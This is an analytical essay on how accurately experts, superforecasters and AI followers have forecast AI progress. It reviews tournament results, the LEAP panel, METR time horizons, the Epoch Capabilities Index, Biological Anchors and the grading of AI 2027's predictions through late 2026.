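A larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters and covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

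The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
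| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but still did poorly. If these had been yes-or-no questions, the experts' average Brier score would have been about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The four results are also closely related, because better language models produced all of them, so they are weaker evidence of the experts' advantage than four unrelated results would be.

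The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their advantage on AI may have come partly from a general optimism about technology, and not only from knowing the research.

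Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

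Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing the right group. The median of all participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's answers. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The questions suited these rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen.

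The results don't show whose long-term views to trust. Participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions were not noticeably more or less worried about human extinction or other disasters by 2100. Further questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What the superforecasters had missed

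The MATH question is a rare case where we can check whether forecasters had missed a published result. Participants gave their initial forecasts around July 2022, about when Google published the Minerva result. The superforecasters' combined forecast gave only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% in 2024. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) attributes this low estimate to their failure to anticipate Minerva. The experts did not make the same mistake, perhaps simply because they had heard about the result in time.

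Forecasters are likely to make this kind of error when there is too much research to read, although one paper would have been enough to avoid it if they had known to look for it. Participants gave their final forecasts around October, after they had had time to read the Minerva paper and argue with one another. The superforecasters raised their estimates but still expected less progress than the experts did, so not knowing about Minerva explains only part of the difference.

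Other relevant information was not public, so forecasters could not have found it by reading more. In a reply to Steinhardt's article, a participant in both contests recalled skipping the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before OpenAI released it.

Practice in giving ranges also mattered, and that skill has little to do with how many subfields a person understands. Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as the experts' 80%. But Steinhardt gave a 5% chance of a score above 97.5%, while the experts gave a 5% chance of a score above 95%. Steinhardt thinks most novice forecasters don't realise how wide such a range has to be.

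### A monthly panel

Repeated surveys can show how forecasters respond to surprises, which a single tournament cannot. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys described by Murphy and colleagues. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

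In the first three surveys, individual experts disagreed widely, but the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts as groups. Computer scientists' forecasts, for example, did not differ noticeably from economists'. Of the institute's 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Members of the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of questions.

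The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, soon proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best system to score 14% on the benchmark's hardest section in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to Todd, the record was 53% by the end of 2025.

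Chance may account for part of this error. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 attempted a set of only 15 problems. It solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved one each. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20. Taking the best result from many systems as the benchmark's record also favours lucky ones. But luck can hardly explain both 33% and 53%, and the experts' forecast for 2030 should have allowed for five more years of progress.

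By May 2026, the time horizon at 80% success had also nearly reached the panel's forecasts for the end of the year. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when this horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert's date was 2030, the median superforecaster's 2028 and the public's 2037.

These answers are hard to reconcile. The median expert expected the record to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by December, slightly more than doubling in about eight months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight is also slightly more than a doubling, but the experts' date for it was at least three years later. Medians of separate questions needn't match any one person's beliefs, and progress may in fact slow down. Still, a lack of knowledge about AI does not easily explain the mismatch, because the experts already expected rapid growth in the near term, though they seem to have assumed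 it would soon slow.

Superforecasters have changed their views more than experts have. In mid-2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Superforecasters now also expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do, in 2047 rather than 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. In 2022 they were much more sceptical about AI than the experts. If that was because they knew too little about AI research, they have since learned what they lacked without becoming researchers.

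### How the institute reported one question

In LEAP, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. This was described as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and became LEAP's best-known early result. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

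Suppose a respondent believes rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. The respondent could reasonably give either answer, and neither is the 20% that readers want to know. Some respondents may also have given their own probability of rapid progress by mistake. By December 2025 the institute had corrected its wording to describe the 23% as the expected share of the panel.

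The post also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. People therefore disagree about future AI partly because they disagree about what it can do today. More reading or testing could reduce their disagreement about today's AI, but not the uncertainty about discoveries nobody has made.

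The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. The post cites a 2023 study by the institute in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events.

Later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute ask what would follow if AI progress were slow or rapid, rather than how many people will choose each scenario. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. This separates disagreement about the pace of AI from disagreement about its effects, although only the forecasts for the scenario that happens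 can be scored.

Experts and superforecasters often agree closely in these surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. This did not resolve the question, because Anthropic had already released the models.

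### Biologists forecasting AI

Some forecasts require knowledge of AI and of another subject. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI would gain several abilities that might help someone cause an epidemic. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, tests by the institute and SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model could already do this.

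The error affected the experts' estimates of risk. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk was already about five times their starting estimate.

These experts knew biology well, and 78% of them had doctorates, but they followed AI research from outside the field, which may have led them to underestimate current models. Reading more would not have revealed o3's result on the virology test before anyone had measured it. They could have learned more by trying the best available models on similar problems. The generalists also underestimated the models, so forecasting skill did not make up for the missing information. The study had no separate group of AI researchers,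 who might have known the models better but the laboratory work less well.

Biologists can also overestimate AI. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues studied, the specialists expected language models to help novices much more than they did. Unlike the virology test, the trial measured whether people could complete physical work with AI's advice. Someone forecasting AI's effects on biology has to predict both how well AI will answer questions and how useful those answers will be, and may overestimate one while underestimating the other.

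### Forecasters who follow AI closely

People who follow AI out of interest have come closer on some benchmarks. The AI Digest, an educational website about AI, invited its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, analysed the 421 responses. About 73% of respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Respondents as a whole were unusually optimistic about the pace of progress, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

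The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so two of the starting scores changed.

| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning tasks, expert reference = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
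| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents' forecasts were very close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, somewhat too high on SWE-bench, and too low on Cybench and one other benchmark. Some had not looked at past trends on Cybench, while others expected companies to avoid publicising high scores that might suggest dangerous abilities. The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and related risks from medium to high, which it did. Although they followed AI closely, they made the same mistake as the biologists.

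The revenue figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The forecast was too low partly because the survey listed OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 instead of December. Epoch AI puts the correct starting total at about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecaster's growth rate to that total gives a forecast of about $21.8 billion, which would have cut the error by about 40%. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year.

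Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on short-term questions as those who expected it later. Some people with long timelines also expect rapid progress on benchmarks, but doubt that benchmarks measure what human-level AI requires. As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term forecast was more likely to be right.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, submitted forecasts about a week before OpenAI announced o3. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra underestimated FrontierMath, overestimated the other benchmarks and predicted only $17 billion in revenue. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 included a serious error. Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write a publishable paper for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal from scratch, but AI was producing results of that standard well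 before the end of the year.

The survey's respondents and the experts on LEAP mostly answered different questions, so the survey doesn't show that following AI closely makes people more accurate than those experts. Optimistic people were also more likely to take part, and 2025 was a year of rapid progress, so the same forecasts might have been badly wrong in a slower year.

### Eighteen months of forecasts compared

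In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of results with Todd's own forecasts and those of AI experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders. Todd had joined LEAP in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The table shows some of the forecasts for the end of 2026, including LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro.

| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | What happened |
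|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hardest section | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most people about 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | About 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 than the AI Digest's respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Most of the LEAP panel was even more pessimistic. Only 23% of its experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have largely mastered the benchmark by the end of 2030.

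In Todd's ranking, AI experts came ahead of superforecasters and the public. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Events they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, was also among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved at about 70–90% of the speed it described, though it underestimated revenue. Most groups were right to expect little visible effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026.

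The groups rank in almost the same order for accuracy as for optimism. When progress is faster than nearly everyone expects, the most optimistic group will usually come closest, whether it has better information or a stronger tendency to expect rapid change. Company leaders have private information, but they also have commercial reasons to promise fast progress, and their public statements are often too vague to score the way tournament forecasts are. Todd's comparison is useful evidence about this period, but it can't show which group would have been most accurate if progress had slowed.

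Todd describes two personal errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. Todd also overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark may reflect the same rate of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because the score doubles in both cases. Correcting these mistakes at the end of 2025 did not require learning another subfield, and Todd's forecasts improved afterwards.

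### Missing knowledge or an expectation of slow change?

Forecasters overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture, the reliability of image recognition, public concern about technology, and how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. They therefore did not simply expect everything to change slowly, which would have led them to underestimate progress in every field.

Forecasters underestimate fast changes and overestimate slow ones partly because they are reasonably uncertain. Suppose a forecaster knows that one of two technologies will improve fourfold and the other not at all, but doesn't know which. A middling forecast for both is sensible, although it will be too low for one and too high for the other. Even a well-calibrated forecaster can therefore seem, in hindsight, to have underestimated the technology that improved.

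That excuse is weaker when forecasters keep making similar errors in the same field. They underestimated AI's scores on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and again in the tournament, and then its scores on LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath. After the first few errors, they should have expected faster progress or given wider ranges. Superforecasters did eventually raise their expectations. The most common mistake seems to have been doubting that rapid proportional growth would continue, which also fits the errors about revenue and the dates for eight-hour tasks.

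The volume of research explains little here beyond the superforecasters' first forecast on MATH. Other information the forecasters lacked, such as GPT-4's score and o3's result on the virology test, was not in the literature.

Interdependence is harder to rule out as a cause of forecasting errors. Forecasters erred in the same direction on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but underestimating a single factor, such as growth in computing power, could also produce that pattern. The AI Digest's respondents came close on several benchmarks at once, which suggests that people can sometimes predict the combined effect of advances without knowing how they interact.

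The specialisation limit has the least support. Experts had an advantage over superforecasters on AI in 2022, but by 2026 the two groups gave similar forecasts, and on LEAP the forecasts of computer scientists differed little from those of economists. But none of these comparisons tests the limit directly, because they group researchers in computer vision, robotics and language models together.

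## Trend lines and models: forecasting without following every subfield

The strongest reply to the three limits is that a forecaster can predict progress without understanding the research, by measuring what AI systems achieve in total and continuing the curve, as Russell and Norvig did for chess. If advances in separate subfields average out, the total should rise fairly smoothly, whichever papers caused the rise. Simple rules also have a decent record. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the current trend.

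The method needs a measure of AI ability as good as chess ratings. Most forecasters now use one of two candidates, METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures a time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

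p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the 50% horizon is eight hours, the agent should complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people. An agent succeeds about half the time on tasks at its horizon, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Somebody who already knew the code might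 need much less time.

METR's task suite is weakest on long tasks. The version that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the others.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of ability. A single benchmark can't support a long trend, because AI systems soon approach full marks on it, as they did on MMLU. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, using a statistical model of the kind that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers:

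score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A is the ability of the AI system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best match all the scores at once. Two systems that took different tests can still be rated on the same scale if other systems took both tests.

Index points, unlike hours, have no natural meaning. As a rule of thumb, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* equates about five points with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, based on the models METR has measured. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch AI puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per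 doubling, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at the first rate and every 3.7 months at the second. This is close to what METR finds but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's measurements.

### Twenty months of extrapolation

Kwa, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in March 2025, when the best model had one of about an hour. They found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Suppose somebody had used their trend to forecast November 2026, 20 months later. If d is the doubling time in months,

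horizon = 1 hour × 2^(20/d)

If time horizons double every seven months, the forecast is about 7 hours, compared with 32 if they double every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, almost four times the forecast from the long-run seven-month trend. The comparison is rough because the 27 hours comes from a newer and harder set of tasks. METR considered the old set unreliable above 16 hours.

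A forecast made by extending a trend line depends heavily on the year the trend starts. When METR re-estimated the doubling time in January 2026, it got 131 days using models released since 2023 and 89 days using only those released since 2024. From the same one-hour start, the first figure gives about 25 hours for November 2026 and the second about 115, more than four times as long. A forecaster who extends the curve instead of following the research still has to choose which years of data to use.

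Knowledge of the research can help with the choice. The faster growth began around the time developers started training language models heavily with reinforcement learning and letting them reason for longer. That was a good reason to prefer the recent slope, but the same knowledge suggested that the slope would not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold and add only 9% to its total bill. If it already spends half, the same increase would make the bill more than five times as large.

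The argument is sensible, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. The rise of reinforcement learning, a development in one subfield, was therefore enough to explain why the old trend had failed, but not to predict when the new one would end.

A forecaster could instead wait for the data to show a change of slope, but the data are noisy. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (April 2026) reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. Lee thought it was still unclear whether growth had accelerated. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of ability, mostly in programming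 and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found none on a fourth, but had only about a year of earlier data for it.

### Problems with the ruler

The way METR measures tasks could also make steady progress look uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

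On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of an hour. Models therefore crossed the easy stretch at about the time growth seemed to speed up, so some of the acceleration may be an artefact. Not all of it can be, because Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a doubling every 3.7 months on a part of the scale where Fithian found that difficulty rises regularly.

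Errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons much more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a forecast date by roughly five months. The doubling time would be affected if METR happened to time stronger people on its harder tasks, because those tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

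People also disagree strongly about whether time horizons are growing faster than exponentially. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues listed this dispute among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, since the answer changes the forecast enormously. Suppose the horizon doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first four doublings take just under 14 months instead of 16, a difference that would be hard to see in METR's data. But even infinitely many of these doublings would take only 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite by then. With a constant four-month doubling, it would grow from 27 hours to about 14 years of full-time work over the same period. METR tested a curve of this accelerating kind on models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better, but that result is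 weak evidence about the years since.

### What a benchmark hour is worth

Even a perfectly measured horizon is useful for AI timelines only if success on METR's tasks carries over to other work. METR itself cautions that it may not, because its tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. It also points out that Claude Mythos, whose time horizon alarmed many people, was close to trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

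Naam makes this criticism most concretely, using records companies have released of their staff's AI use. At Google, agents had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was 16 minutes, even after Naam raised it to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

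The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is constant. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it would delay each milestone by about 20 months without changing the trend. If the gap is growing, the trend itself is wrong. Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks implied.

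Other OpenAI figures suggest the opposite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so at these lower success rates the horizon more than doubled in seven months. The agents' reliability may be improving more slowly than the length of task they can sometimes complete. OpenAI acknowledges that staff may also have changed the kinds of work they gave the agents, in which case neither figure is a clean measure of progress.

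Epoch AI directly tested six models, including the two at the top of its index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### Biological Anchors

Time horizons did not exist when Ajeya Cotra built the Biological Anchors model in 2020. Cotra extrapolated the inputs to AI instead of its abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the method. Cotra made several guesses at how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, for instance by comparison with the human brain, and combined them in a weighted average. The other half of the model was the growth of "effective" computation:

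effective computation = money spent × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

In the model, human-level AI arrives when this product reaches the required amount. All algorithm research is represented by a single growth rate, so forecasters don't have to predict which ideas will succeed.

Astral Codex Ten considers most of the structure of Cotra's model sound. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing power, and Cotra's estimates for spending and hardware prices were close to what happened. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated the improvement at about 200% a year, or a factor of 3.

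An error in a growth rate compounds. After five years, the difference between 1.3-fold and 3-fold growth a year is a factor of about 65. The table shows how this affects the forecast date of human-level AI, assuming it needs 10³⁵ operations with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 used about 10²³. All three rows use Epoch AI's later figure of 3.6-fold annual growth in physical computation.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years to reach 10³⁵ |
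|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| 1.7-fold (Cotra's main source) | 6-fold | 15 |
| 3-fold (later estimate) | 10.8-fold | 12 |

The figure of 1.7 comes from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image recognition models from the years 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra then chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers had worked directly on that benchmark and could not do the same for an AI that nobody had built. Later work suggested the opposite correction. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while efficiency rose faster at the frontier. (Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also show that the gain depends heavily on scale.)

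Cotra admitted in the original report to doing "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and to spending the least time on this component. The report mentions only one other systematic study. The volume of research therefore did not contribute to the error, since anyone who had read everything on the subject in 2020 would have read about two papers. Specialist knowledge might have helped a little. A researcher who trained language models could have warned that image recognition was a poor guide to them, though few people then had reason to measure the difference.

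### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with dated, numerical predictions, so it is unusually easy to check. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how far each quantity had moved with how far *AI 2027* predicted it would move. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the project prefers to average by category.

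Individual results varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The lower figure comes from a graph that the project had published with an error.

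The prediction about how much AI would speed up AI research fell behind because the project had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Measuring the current speedup was as hard as predicting the future one. The project's estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original figure for the start of the scenario.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. That year began 21 months after publication and ended 33 months after it. If reality moves at 0.65 times the scenario's speed, dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it preferred a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. The division assumes that reality stays at a fixed fraction of the scenario's speed, though the scenario's main claim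 is that the speed will change.

The project pushed its own forecasts later during 2025, then brought them forward in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, moved the median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### The forecasts of November 2026

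The next change was larger and had little to do with time horizons. It came from METR's estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues converted this to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They then used several methods to forecast when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

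| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in research speed-up per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
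| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The closeness of these dates is less reassuring because the methods share much of their evidence. Several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so an error there would move those dates in the same direction. The earliest date is the least convincing because Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding at least 96% of their model's runs and trusting the rest, although the model had just failed badly and they could not establish why.

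Outsiders can't check the main evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and Anthropic then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who now works at METR, says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the growth will last only as long as spending keeps rising.

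Some people moved their forecasts towards the new dates without fully accepting them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The post also complains that forecasters who needed METR's report should have believed what the companies were already saying about how fast they were moving.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position in the same month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to equal the best AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in all fields by 2030, largely because of what happened in mathematics.

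### Reasons to expect a slower pace

Patel's inference from mathematics to everything else is questionable, because automatic checking works best in mathematics. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). METR's November results give them some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so this weakness is directly relevant to forecasts of an automated researcher.

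Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly. Their main argument is that how quickly people and organisations adapt will decide how soon society feels the effects. This could be true for almost any trajectory of AI ability. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong by years about the effects on employment or economic growth, which depend on how quickly employers, courts and hospitals change the way they work.

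Ege Erdil disagrees about ability itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by Patel, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, more than a decade later than the AI Futures Project's dates. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two forecasts are closer on the odds of a very early arrival, at 20% against 35–65%, though the milestones and deadlines differ slightly. A plan that takes a 20% chance seriously might be similar under both.

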